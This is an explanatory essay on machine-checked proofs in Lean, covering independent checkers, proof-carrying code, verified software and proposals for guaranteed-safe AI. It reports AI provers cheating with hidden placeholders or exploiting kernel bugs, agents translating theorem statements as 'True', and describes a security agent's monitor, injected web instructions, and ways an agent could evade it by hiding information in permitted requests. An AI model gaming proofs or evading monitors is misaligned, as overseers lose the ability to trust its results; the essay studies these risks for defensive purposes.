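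Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. It is written in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, so its verification extends to the machine code. Lean's developers say they want to verify parts of their compiler too.

Verification also shifts some of the checking to another formal statement. For each version of con-leche, someone has to read the theorem about it and confirm that the definitions of "accepts" and "model" are right.

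Since version 4.35, Lean has had a command that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs Nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A further copy of the official kernel uses stricter memory management, so it should stop rather than give a wrong answer if its memory is corrupted.

### Is the proof of the checker circular?

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This looks circular, since people want con-leche partly because they don't fully trust the official kernel.

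Relying only on con-leche to check that proof would be circular, because a broken checker that accepted everything would also accept the proof of its own consistency. The official kernel's acceptance is stronger evidence. If con-leche could accept a proof of False, the theorem that it can't would be false, and a working kernel would reject any proof of it. So if set theory is consistent and the theorem says what people think it says, con-leche's algorithm can be unsound only if the official kernel wrongly accepted this particular proof.

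A proof written in good faith is unlikely to exploit a kernel bug by accident, because the known bugs require unusual input. But Claude wrote most of this proof, so a sceptic can reasonably ask whether Claude found a bug in the official kernel and used it.

This is much easier to investigate than every proof that arrives from a stranger. The proof of con-leche is a single public file, and its developers have written up the idea behind it. Other kernels can also check it. The arena's tests include one named after con-leche, apparently this same development, and kiota accepts that test in under three minutes. If someone finds another bug in the official kernel, anyone can check the proof again with the corrected version.

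The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Because of Gödel's theorem, even a more elaborate proof would still need some assumption of this kind.

### How con-leche checked the Riemann hypothesis

Breitner's checker, Con-leche, was only a few months old when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was too long for anyone to search by eye for an exploit. Breitner says the community rushed to check the proof and used Con-leche, which accepted it.

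Con-leche's approval was stronger evidence than the approval of another ordinary checker. If the proof was invalid and had exploited a programming mistake in the official kernel, con-leche's algorithm could not have the same mistake unless the proof about con-leche was itself wrong. The other main way con-leche could have approved an invalid proof is through a fault in the software that compiled and ran con-leche.

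Nanoda's verdict helps rule that out, because Nanoda does not use Lean's compiler or runtime. Nobody has verified Nanoda, and it had at least two soundness bugs in 2026, but its weaknesses are different from con-leche's. To get a false proof past both, an attacker would need a single file that exploits both an unknown mistake in Nanoda and a fault in con-leche's compiled program or its proof.

A random hardware error is an even less likely explanation, since so many people had compiled the library on their own machines with the same result.

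### Would a smaller kernel be safer?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) draws a different lesson from the Collatz case. He thinks that proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq put too much into their kernels. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

Suppose a user wants to define the even numbers in stages, starting with 0 and adding n + 2 whenever n is a member. The system could have a built-in rule for such definitions, but the kernel would then have to check that each use of the rule was safe. Alternatively, a program outside the kernel can define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n, and prove from basic axioms that such a set exists. If the program has a bug, the proof fails and the user gets an error message. The bug can't cause a contradiction,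 because the kernel checks the program's proofs.

Isabelle and the other HOL systems handle more complicated types and recursive functions in the same way. Paulson admits that this is "like breaking rocks", but people have to do it only once. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He thinks Isabelle has had slightly more bugs than those two, but far fewer than certain other systems.

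The Collatz bug supports his argument, since it was in the code for nested types, one of the most complicated parts of Lean's kernel. Lean's developers are also moving in his direction. Breitner turned part of his abandoned checker into lean-inductive-models, a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves correctly. The tool caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote for the first of the three flaws fixed in September. Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

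A smaller kernel would not have prevented the overflowing counter, though, because that flaw was in the software underneath it. Most HOL systems also depend on an unverified compiler and runtime.

Paulson also objects to storing proofs so that other programs can check them. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Nanoda had caught all the mistakes in Selsam's first batch. Nanoda rejected proofs that the official kernel would have accepted, although Selsam was looking for bugs on purpose and nobody had believed a false theorem.

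Stored proofs are most useful when the contributor may be hostile, because the recipient can check them in an environment where the contributor's code has never run. De Moura considers this separation one of the main advantages of proof terms.

Exporting and rechecking every proof takes more computing as libraries grow. Tau Ceti has passed 3 million lines, and one repository for a theorem in information theory has more than 50 million. People in the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura concedes that the present method won't work at that size. He wants a more compact format and checkers that recheck only what has changed.

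### Do AI systems try to cheat?

De Moura reports that AI systems sometimes try to cheat. Breitner has not seen one exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and knows only of publicity stunts in which somebody made an agent look sneaky.

They may be talking about different things. An AI system can cheat without a bug in the kernel, as DeepSeek's prover did with its hidden placeholders. Exploiting the kernel is harder, but OpenAI's models have done it when people asked them to. There is much less evidence about whether a model would do so without being asked.

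Two people who work with formal methods have bet $256 on whether, within a year of their announcement, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but is flawed. The proof counts only if at least two experienced Lean programmers have spent time examining it, for example because it claims an important result, and it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.

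The person betting that this will happen has a background in security. He thinks AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, which can grade the models' work automatically, and that such training often produces models that cheat. He also thinks people will not find every soundness bug in time, since some could be very well hidden.

His opponent, who reviews Lean programs at the Mathlib Initiative, agrees with much of this. He expects people to find more soundness bugs and some AI system to exploit one, but he thinks experts would notice within two days. They can safely inspect an exported proof in many ways. For instance, Lean reports an error when somebody writes out the faulty definition in Kumar's file as ordinary source code. An exploit has to pass every such test, including ones its author didn't anticipate.

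The Collatz file is some evidence for his side, since everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. But Kumar didn't try very hard to hide this, and most people would have been suspicious of a sudden disproof of Collatz. A small exploit somewhere in 100 million lines of otherwise valid Lean would be much harder to find, particularly if people already believed the theorem.

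The bet also counts proofs with a subtly wrong formal statement, so the first bettor could win even if every kernel worked perfectly. Because experts often miss mistakes in definitions, he may be more likely to win this way than through a kernel bug.

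## Does the method carry over to software and hardware written by AI?

A kernel can check proofs about programs as well as numbers. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, used such proofs to make code from strangers safe to run. Their test cases included packet filters, small programs that pick out the network data an application wants. The operating system runs these filters with wide access to the machine, so a bad one could crash the computer or read other people's data.

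They called their method proof-carrying code, and its best-known account is Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Each step has a counterpart in mathematics:

| Step | With a program | With a theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient fixes the requirement | Publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read | Publishes a challenge file |
| The contributor does the hard work | Writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy | Writes a proof of the statement |
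| The recipient checks the result | A small checker works out from the program what the proof must establish, then checks the proof | Comparator confirms that the statement is unchanged, and a kernel checks the proof |
| The recipient uses the result | Runs the program without monitoring it | Cites the theorem |

The recipient does not need a signature from the producer or anyone else's opinion of the program. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it and the check fails, or the altered program still obeys the policy and is safe to run.

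Necula and Lee wrote in 1996 that the main practical difficulty was generating the proofs. AI has made that much easier, but somebody still has to decide what to prove. A safety policy only rules out harm, so even a filter that rejects all data can satisfy it. One policy works for many programs, but to know that a program does its job, the recipient needs a specification of that job.

### Specifying a sorting function

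Suppose a company wants a function that sorts lists of whole numbers, and will accept one from anybody who can prove it correct. The company specifies that the output must be in order, with no number larger than the next. An AI system could submit this:

```
def badSort (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List ℕ) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

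The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts it. To repair the specification, the company can also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input:

```
def IsSort (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

With the rearrangement condition added, the only correct output for 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3. That condition wouldn't be enough by itself, because a function that returns its input unchanged would meet it. The course notes *Specifications in Practice* claim that returning an empty list would also meet it, but an empty list is a rearrangement only of itself.

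`IsSort` determines the output for every list of numbers, but the company may care about more than the output. A function that tries every possible order until it finds the right one meets the specification, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orders. The specification also doesn't limit how much memory the function uses or prevent an outsider from learning about the data by timing it. If the company later sorts customers by age, a similar specification won't fully determine the output either, because two 40-year-olds could appear in either order.

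A theorem statement is usually easier to make complete than a software specification. A theorem makes one claim, which mathematicians have often discussed for years before anyone proves it. A program's users depend on many properties and may notice one only when it fails. Omitting a property from the specification usually makes the proof easier rather than causing it to fail, as with mathematical statements that are too weak.

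The very slow sorting function could still be useful as a specification. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by de Moura, recommends writing a simple program that is obviously correct, having AI write a fast one, and proving that the two give the same results.

The wording of a specification also affects how hard the proof is. For example, two equivalent definitions of "in order" are that each number is no larger than the next, and that the numbers at every pair of positions in the list are in order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* (2023), a textbook chapter, shows that a key step is much harder to prove with the second definition. It recommends proving the easier version and then proving that it implies the other. The recipient can therefore ask for whichever version is easier to read.

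### What testing found in lean-zip

In early 2026 Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean with minimal guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. De Moura calls the size limit an artifact of how the AI built the proof. By June, Lean's developers were presenting a version in which the user chooses the limit.

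The round-trip property is a good specification because it can be stated in a few lines, however long the code is. But two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so it doesn't show that lean-zip shrinks data or follows the zlib format. It also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, whereas people decompress strangers' files, some of which are damaged or malicious.

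In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip with such files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude, which ran the tests, might have given up early if it had known the code was verified. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures. Sixteen fuzzers executed the code more than 105 million times over about 19 hours.

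They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Such errors have caused security holes in C compression libraries for decades. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, called it one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

But the tests exposed two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and which nobody had proved anything about. The parser did not compare the size given in a header with the file's actual size, so a small malformed file could make the program request more memory than the machine had, and crash.

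The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which did not check for overflow when it calculated how much memory to reserve for an array. It could reserve far too little, and the program would then write past the end of the array. The bug affected every version of Lean released until then. Lean (2026) lists the fix in version 4.29.1, released on 14 April.

Some programmers objected that the title of Gopinathan's post suggested an error in the proof or in Lean's kernel, although the post explains that both bugs were outside what the proofs covered. Fixing the runtime and the parser does not invalidate the theorem.

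Gopinathan replied that the whole program is a fair target when people call a system verified. Someone whose bitcoins are stolen through a memory error will find little comfort in learning that the error was in the runtime, especially if the software's makers advertised it as bug-free. Gopinathan also pointed out that the parser is part of lean-zip.

The objection is right about the theorem, and the title is misleading. But Gopinathan's standard is the useful one for someone deciding whether to run the program, because an attacker can choose which part to attack. The results also show that the proofs worked where people had applied them. Gopinathan compares the results with a 2011 study of C compilers, which found bugs in the unverified front end of the verified compiler CompCert but none in its verified optimisations.

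### From a proved program to a chip

Unlike a theorem that a kernel has accepted, a program has to run, and each time it does, its users rely on a compiler, a runtime, an operating system and a processor. People can prove some of these layers correct too.

CompCert translates C into assembly, a readable form of machine code. Its developers proved in Rocq that the assembly does only what the original program allows. The first version took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents directed by one expert moved the core of a recent version to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction.

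The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. Everything compiled, but the first audit found that the agents had translated 1,091 theorem statements as `True`, which has a one-word proof. Other agents then compared the translation with the original in repeated rounds of review and repair before the main work on proofs began. The finished compiler has all 4,908 required proofs, which use only Lean's three standard axioms.

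Its main theorem covers the steps between parsing the C code and assembling and linking the result. Users still have to trust the parser, assembler and linker, as well as Lean's compiler and runtime, but they don't have to trust every part in between. For example, an unverified program assigns values to the processor's registers, and a verified program checks each assignment. Similarly, Lean's kernel checks the proofs that tactics produce.

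The theorem also lets people accept changes to the compiler from an AI system. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster without losing the correctness proof. On 29 test programs, code compiled by its best Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than code compiled by the original CompCert. The same experiment in Rocq reduced running time by 2.3%. There was only one attempt in each system, so this is weak evidence that Lean is better for such work, but in both cases a kernel had checked the new optimisations.

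*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) extends the method to hardware. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed a small group of AI agents for five weeks using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The agents produced application code, a verified compiler, a small multitasking system, and a processor design. No human reviewed a proof or wrote any of the circuit code. In August, Hickey submitted the design to a service that manufactures many small chips together.

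Different tools check different links in the hardware part of this chain:

| What has to be true | What checks it |
|---|---|
| The design files generated from Lean meet their specification | Lean's kernel |
| The Verilog, a text description of the circuit, matches those files | An equivalence check by a SAT solver |
| Turning the Verilog into logic gates preserves its behaviour | A miter, which gives two circuits the same inputs and compares their outputs |
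| The final list of gates matches the Verilog | An equivalence check by a SAT solver |

A SAT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. Here the formula describes an input on which two circuits behave differently, so the circuits are equivalent if the solver shows that the formula has no solution. Lean's kernel could not check these links because no general tool for importing Verilog into Lean existed in August 2026. Anyone who relies on the result must therefore trust the solver and the software that produces the formula.

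A mistake in any link can ruin the chip, so the risks add up as in the union bound, and checking one link with a kernel doesn't reduce the risk from the others. If the Verilog describes the wrong circuit, a list of gates that passes an equivalence check against it will be wrong in the same way.

Agents wrote much of the Verilog directly. Of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) in the first submission, 288 came from files that Lean's kernel had checked and 614 from the agents' own Verilog. Three agents had each built a checker, and the checkers gave conflicting results twice before the agents reconciled them. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chips in May 2027, so nobody has tested one yet.

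### How often can AI prove code correct?

Tests can miss rare failures, and an untrusted author may hide one on purpose. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give a simple calculation. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, the chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Several benchmarks therefore ask AI models for proofs. According to *P³* (2026), they differ in how much the model has to write. Some provide only an English description and require a specification, a program and a proof. Others provide the specification, and some also provide the program, so the model writes only the proof.

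*Verina* (2025) tests all three skills with 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model in the original study wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and adequate specifications for 51.0%, but proofs for only 3.6%. Proof scores have risen enormously since then:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier score for proofs | Score in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 tasks in Lean | 3.6% | All 189 resolved |
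| AlgoVeri | 77 classical algorithms | 62.3% | All 77 resolved |
| NTP4VC | 600 proof obligations from industrial software | 3.0% | 597 resolved |
| CLEVER | 161 tasks in Lean | 54.0% | 113 resolved of the 143 that work in a newer version of Lean |
| VeriContest | 1,007 problems in Rust | 13.95% | All 1,007 proved |

The new scores in the first four rows come from *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, built at Amazon, uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training. "Resolved" means the system proved either the required statement or its negation. On NTP4VC, for example, it found 588 proofs and 9 refutations.

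The VeriContest result is from Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours for $1,792, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The earlier score was for a single attempt in Verus, a different verification tool, so the two aren't directly comparable. But Opus 5.5 also proved in Verus 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, so the switch to Lean probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

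The translation could have made the specifications easier to satisfy, so Serbanuta and colleagues ran them on the benchmark's test cases. A specification had to accept every correct output and reject every deliberately altered one. This check would have exposed the faulty sorting specification, which accepts an empty list as the result of sorting 3, 1, 3. The test cases validated 658 of the 1,007 specifications. The researchers checked 211 of the other 349 individually, mostly with an AI agent, and found none wrong or too weak. The remaining 138 belonged to two groups from which they reviewed only a sample.

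In all these results, somebody else supplied the program and its specification. Amrollahi and colleagues made the task harder by giving models only the specification and asking them to write the code and prove it correct. On Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 did this for 29 of the 189 tasks and GPT-5.1 for 35. On VeriBench, a set of 153 tasks that includes ordinary Python functions and security problems, each model succeeded once. Both models are now well behind the best, and each had at most 50 attempts at a proof. More than half of their Verina programs passed every test but had neither a proof nor a refutation.

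Realistic code can still be hard for newer models. Ganguly and colleagues had AI write Rust solutions to programming puzzles and translated them into Lean, keeping details such as limits on the size of numbers. Their system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about these programs, with half an hour for each. It proved 84.1% of those about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which set out what a function requires and guarantees. But Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports a score of 94% for the company's own prover on VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 tasks from real software.

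Proofs also take much less effort than they used to. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). The blogger wrote a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean and asked several language models to prove four properties of one of its tables. They took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, but they had to rewrite the code that builds the table to make the proof easier. The decompressor also ran ten times slower than the standard tool.

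### Bugs that reviewers missed

Trying to prove a program correct can be useful even when the proof fails. In December 2025, Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported that the company's system had proved 160 of the 189 formal specifications in the Verina benchmark correct and 23 false. Researchers had prepared the benchmark's tasks by hand, and the false specifications showed where it had errors.

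Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, compared proofs with AI reviews of the same designs. Monad accepts transactions before it has everyone's latest balance, so each account keeps a reserve of 10 coins for fees. The company wanted to prove that every account can pay the fees for its accepted transactions, because the network could halt if one couldn't.

The first draft of the design checked only the sender's balance after each transaction. But Bob's transaction can trigger code that empties Alice's account, leaving her unable to pay for a transaction the network has already accepted. The company found this mistake in 2025 while writing a proof in Rocq, before anyone had written the program. In June 2026 it gave the same draft to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed the mistake but found another that may have been subtler.

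The finished proof was about a model of the design, and the C++ program still contained a bug that crashed a computer on the test network. Claude missed the bug when it reviewed the code. It missed it again when it was given a formal specification and asked to sketch a proof, and the sketch it produced was invalid. It found the bug when asked to look for a counterexample to the same specification.

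Category Labs concludes that developers should write the specification, ask AI for counterexamples, fix the design, and only then ask for a proof. In its experience, agents can spend days trying to prove something false, then find a counterexample almost immediately when asked for one. The evidence comes from a handful of bugs at one company, and newer models sometimes found a bug without a proof where older models had needed one. Even so, reviewers seem to be more effective when given a precise question, and writing a specification is much quicker than proving it.

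### Where checking pays

Proof checking is most valuable when the specification is short compared with the program and many people depend on the result. A compiler is a good example, because its specification, "the compiled program does only what the source allows", stays the same however many optimisations people add.

In cryptography, a standard defines what the code must compute, while fast implementations are long and change with each new processor. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt with Aeneas, which translates the library's Rust code into Lean. Engineers can keep writing ordinary Rust, but anyone who relies on the proofs must trust the translation. Even if the output is correct, an attacker may be able to work out a secret key if the running time depends on it, so timing needs a separate specification and proof.

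Parsers handle files from strangers, and lean-zip is an example of what can go wrong when one is not verified. A useful specification could require the parser to return a valid result or an error for every input, without crashing. A company can also prove that its access control system lets nobody in unless some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Amazon has used Lean to verify Cedar, its system for evaluating such rules.

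Proof checking helps less when the specification is as long as the program. A payroll program consists largely of tax rules and exceptions, so a formal specification has to repeat them all. Somebody who misunderstands the law can make the same mistake in both, and the proof will succeed.

For some qualities, nobody knows how to write the specification. Category Labs wants Monad to be easy to use but finds this hard to define formally. In an internal review, Category Labs discovered that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. The theorem about fees didn't prevent this, because cancelling too many transactions doesn't stop anyone from paying fees. The company could state the missing property precisely only after seeing the problem.

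People may also disagree about what a program should do. De Moura points out that a specification for a medical device or a voting system involves values as well as logic. A public formal specification lets people see the choices behind it, but they still have to argue about whether those choices are right.

Even then, a recipient can ask for a proof of a narrower property. Nobody can formally define a good photo editor, but a producer could prove that an editor never changes files outside the folder the user chose. This is a safety policy like Necula's, and the recipient can enforce it without trusting the person or AI that wrote the program.

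## Can it vouch for claims about the physical world or about AI behaviour?

A proof that a photo editor only accesses files in one folder is about the program itself. But people often want to know about something outside the computer, such as whether a drug works or whether an AI system will hurt anyone. A proof checker can help only after somebody has described these things in a formal language, and it can't check whether the description is accurate.

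Take a refrigerator for vaccines that must stay within 2 degrees of its target temperature. An engineer believes that its controller removes a tenth of any deviation every minute. In Lean, with `x k` for the deviation after k minutes:

```
theorem stays_in_range (x : ℕ → ℝ) (start : |x 0| ≤ 2)
    (step : ∀ k, x (k + 1) = 0.9 * x k) :
    ∀ k, |x k| ≤ 2 := by
  intro k
  induction k with
  | zero => exact start
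  | succ k ih =>
    obtain ⟨low, high⟩ := abs_le.mp ih
    rw [step k]
    exact abs_le.mpr ⟨by linarith, by linarith⟩
```

The hypothesis `step` is the engineer's model of the refrigerator. The proof is by induction: if the deviation is at most 2 degrees now, it will be at most 1.8 degrees a minute later. Mejari and colleagues prove a more general version as an introductory example for control engineers. The theorem covers every future minute, which testing cannot do.

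Suppose someone leaves the door ajar, which adds 1 degree every minute. The deviation climbs towards 10 degrees, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and the vaccines spoil. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this refrigerator because `step` is false.

The engineer can get a more useful theorem by assuming only a limit on outside influences, rather than their exact effect. If they change the temperature by at most 0.2 degrees a minute, the deviation still never exceeds 2, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2. But whether 0.2 is a safe limit depends on the room, the door and the people who use it, and somebody has to measure that.

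### What the kernel checked, and why it applies

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) studies AI agents that have permission to look for security holes in a client's website but must not attack anyone else. It separates two layers of confidence: what the kernel checked, and why the result applies to the system that people actually run.

An alignment contract is a formal description of what such an agent may do. In the main example, the agent may contact only subdomains of example.com. It may make at most 10,000 requests, using only GET and HEAD, the two kinds of web request that normally just read data. It may not touch local files or start other programs, and it may report only to the operator's dashboard. A program called a monitor checks each action beforehand and blocks any that would break the contract. If a web page contains hidden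 instructions to send the findings to another site, the agent might try to obey them, but the monitor would block the request.

David and colleagues proved in Lean that the actions the monitor allows satisfy the contract whatever the agent attempts, even if the agent is malicious or under an attacker's control. This proof is also by induction, since the monitor allows an action only if it satisfies the contract given everything allowed so far.

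The second layer depends on the assumption that every action passes through the monitor with a correct description. David and colleagues state this assumption and don't claim that Lean checked it. It can fail in ordinary ways. A monitor in the operating system can detect where an encrypted request is going but not whether it is a GET request, so it could not enforce this contract. The model also records a request's destination but not the page, so the monitor can't distinguish a harmless page from one that deletes something when visited. An agent could also hide information in the content or timing of permitted requests, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

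### A false theorem in particle physics

Physicists derive predictions from models, and a kernel can find mistakes in the derivation. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues (2006), is a standard reference on a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics that has two sets of Higgs fields instead of one. The potential energy of these fields must be stable, meaning that it never goes below some fixed value, and the paper's main theorem gave a test for stability.

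Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add a physics paper's results to Physlib, a Lean library for physics. The work was meant to be routine, because the physics paper was highly mathematical and seemed unlikely to contain an error, but its main theorem turned out to be false.

The 2006 paper writes the energy as r·J₂ + r²·J₄. r measures the size of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on k, a list of three numbers that describes how the two sets of fields compare. The theorem rested on the claim that the potential is stable if, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is 0 and J₂ is not negative. This condition guarantees a lower bound on the energy for each k, but those bounds can decrease without limit as k changes, so no single bound works for every k.

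In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ is the second number in k and J₄ is (1 − the first number)². For k = (cos t, −sin t, 0), the energy is lowest at −J₂²/(4J₄) when t is a small positive angle:

| Angle t, in radians | J₂ | J₄ | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 | 0.21 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.000025 | −100 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0000000025 | −10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The potential passes the published test, even at t = 0, where the energy is 0 whatever the size of the fields. But at small enough angles, the energy can fall below any given number. The correct test also requires a single constant c for which J₂² ≤ 4c·J₄ whenever J₂ is negative. Maniatis and colleagues include the missing condition in a revised version of their paper and thank Tooby-Smith.

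The error probably had little effect, because it matters only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the J₄ part. Tooby-Smith believes it is the first non-trivial error found by formalizing a research-level physics paper, and worries that it appeared in one of the first papers anyone tried to formalize. One paper can't establish an error rate, but this one seemed less likely than most to contain an error, which is a good reason to check others.

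The kernel can't check whether nature has a second set of Higgs fields. Physlib's contributors choose a starting point, as physicists do in their papers, and derive its consequences. Tooby-Smith labels each formal item as an input or a result. The formula for the energy is an input, which only experiments can test.

### Experiments, datasets and literature reviews

In most empirical research, deduction is a much smaller part of what readers have to trust. Suppose a stranger reports that 60 of 100 patients recovered with a new drug and 40 of 100 without it. Lean could check that a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the drug had no effect and patients were assigned to it at random. But it couldn't check that the patients exist, that the assignment was random, or that somebody counted the recoveries fairly, so the stranger could attach a valid proof to invented numbers.

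Similarly, a proof can show that no entry in a dataset appears twice, but not that the labels are right. It can show that a literature review averaged its studies' results correctly, but not that the reviewer included the studies with conflicting results.

Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that a program can settle whether a text is a proof, because the answer depends only on definitions and axioms, but that no such program exists for the true chance of recovery, which depends on the world. Whoever receives the drug study must repeat the experiment, inspect the records or rely on the researchers' reputation, so it matters again who did the work.

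The same goes for most evidence about AI behaviour. A company's report that its model refused 10,000 dangerous requests describes an experiment, and even a perfect record wouldn't show how the model will respond to the next request.

### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs for advanced AI because they consider tests inadequate. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people should build artificial general intelligence to provably meet requirements set by humans, and that no other path guarantees control. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* that December, Tegmark (2023) described the aim as making harm impossible under the laws of physics.

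Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought such proposals together in a framework with three parts:

| Part | What it provides | In the refrigerator example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects the world | The controller removes a tenth of the deviation each minute, and outside influences add at most 0.2 degrees |
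| Safety specification | A formal statement of which effects are acceptable | The deviation never exceeds 2 degrees |
| Verifier | A proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, relative to the world model | Lean checks the proof |

The framework is less strict than its name suggests. It accepts a limit on the probability of harm, and sometimes an estimate of that limit, if nobody can find a full proof. World models can range from tested learned simulators to models verified against the laws of physics. A single system can use a strict model for its sensors and a looser one for the people around it.

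Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely to show why tests are not enough. This record is good evidence only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges to show what theory can do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. The comparison is encouraging for machines that resemble bridges. Engineers could improve bridges because they learned to model loads and materials, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will respond to an AI system.

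### Is an adequate world model possible?

Many critics think the world is too complicated to model well enough. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replied in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. Ammann's main answer is that the model has to include everything that could happen, as the limit of 0.2 degrees does for the refrigerator, but doesn't have to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

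This answer works where science can supply useful limits. Ammann suggests using the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't recommend it for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, objects that its supporters cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that it is important.

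Ammann wants the method to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate people, and another commenter reasonably asks how anyone could write down reliable limits on human psychology. Ammann proposes keeping people from interacting with such a system directly and accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. If a question has 1,024 correct answers, the system can hide a 10-bit message in its choice. If there is only one, the system can give it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for sorting a list of numbers, but most questions people want to ask an advanced AI have many acceptable answers.

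Errors in the model also add up over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Ammann therefore suggests guarantees for short periods, which people would have to renew. Another option is to run a simple backup controller beside the advanced one. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup if they differ.

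Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. For example, a thermometer in a refrigerator would soon show that somebody had left the door open. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. He has a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests that no such backup is necessary.

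### Harm, large networks and physical attacks

Nobody has a formal definition of harm that works in every situation. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require an AI system never to give advice that it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm can fail once a system optimises for it. If a specification limits complaints, for example, the system could satisfy it by making complaints hard to submit.

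Ammann replies that a specification can rule out certain states, such as an overloaded power line, without capturing everything people value. This approach is reasonable for a power grid but helps little with a general-purpose assistant.

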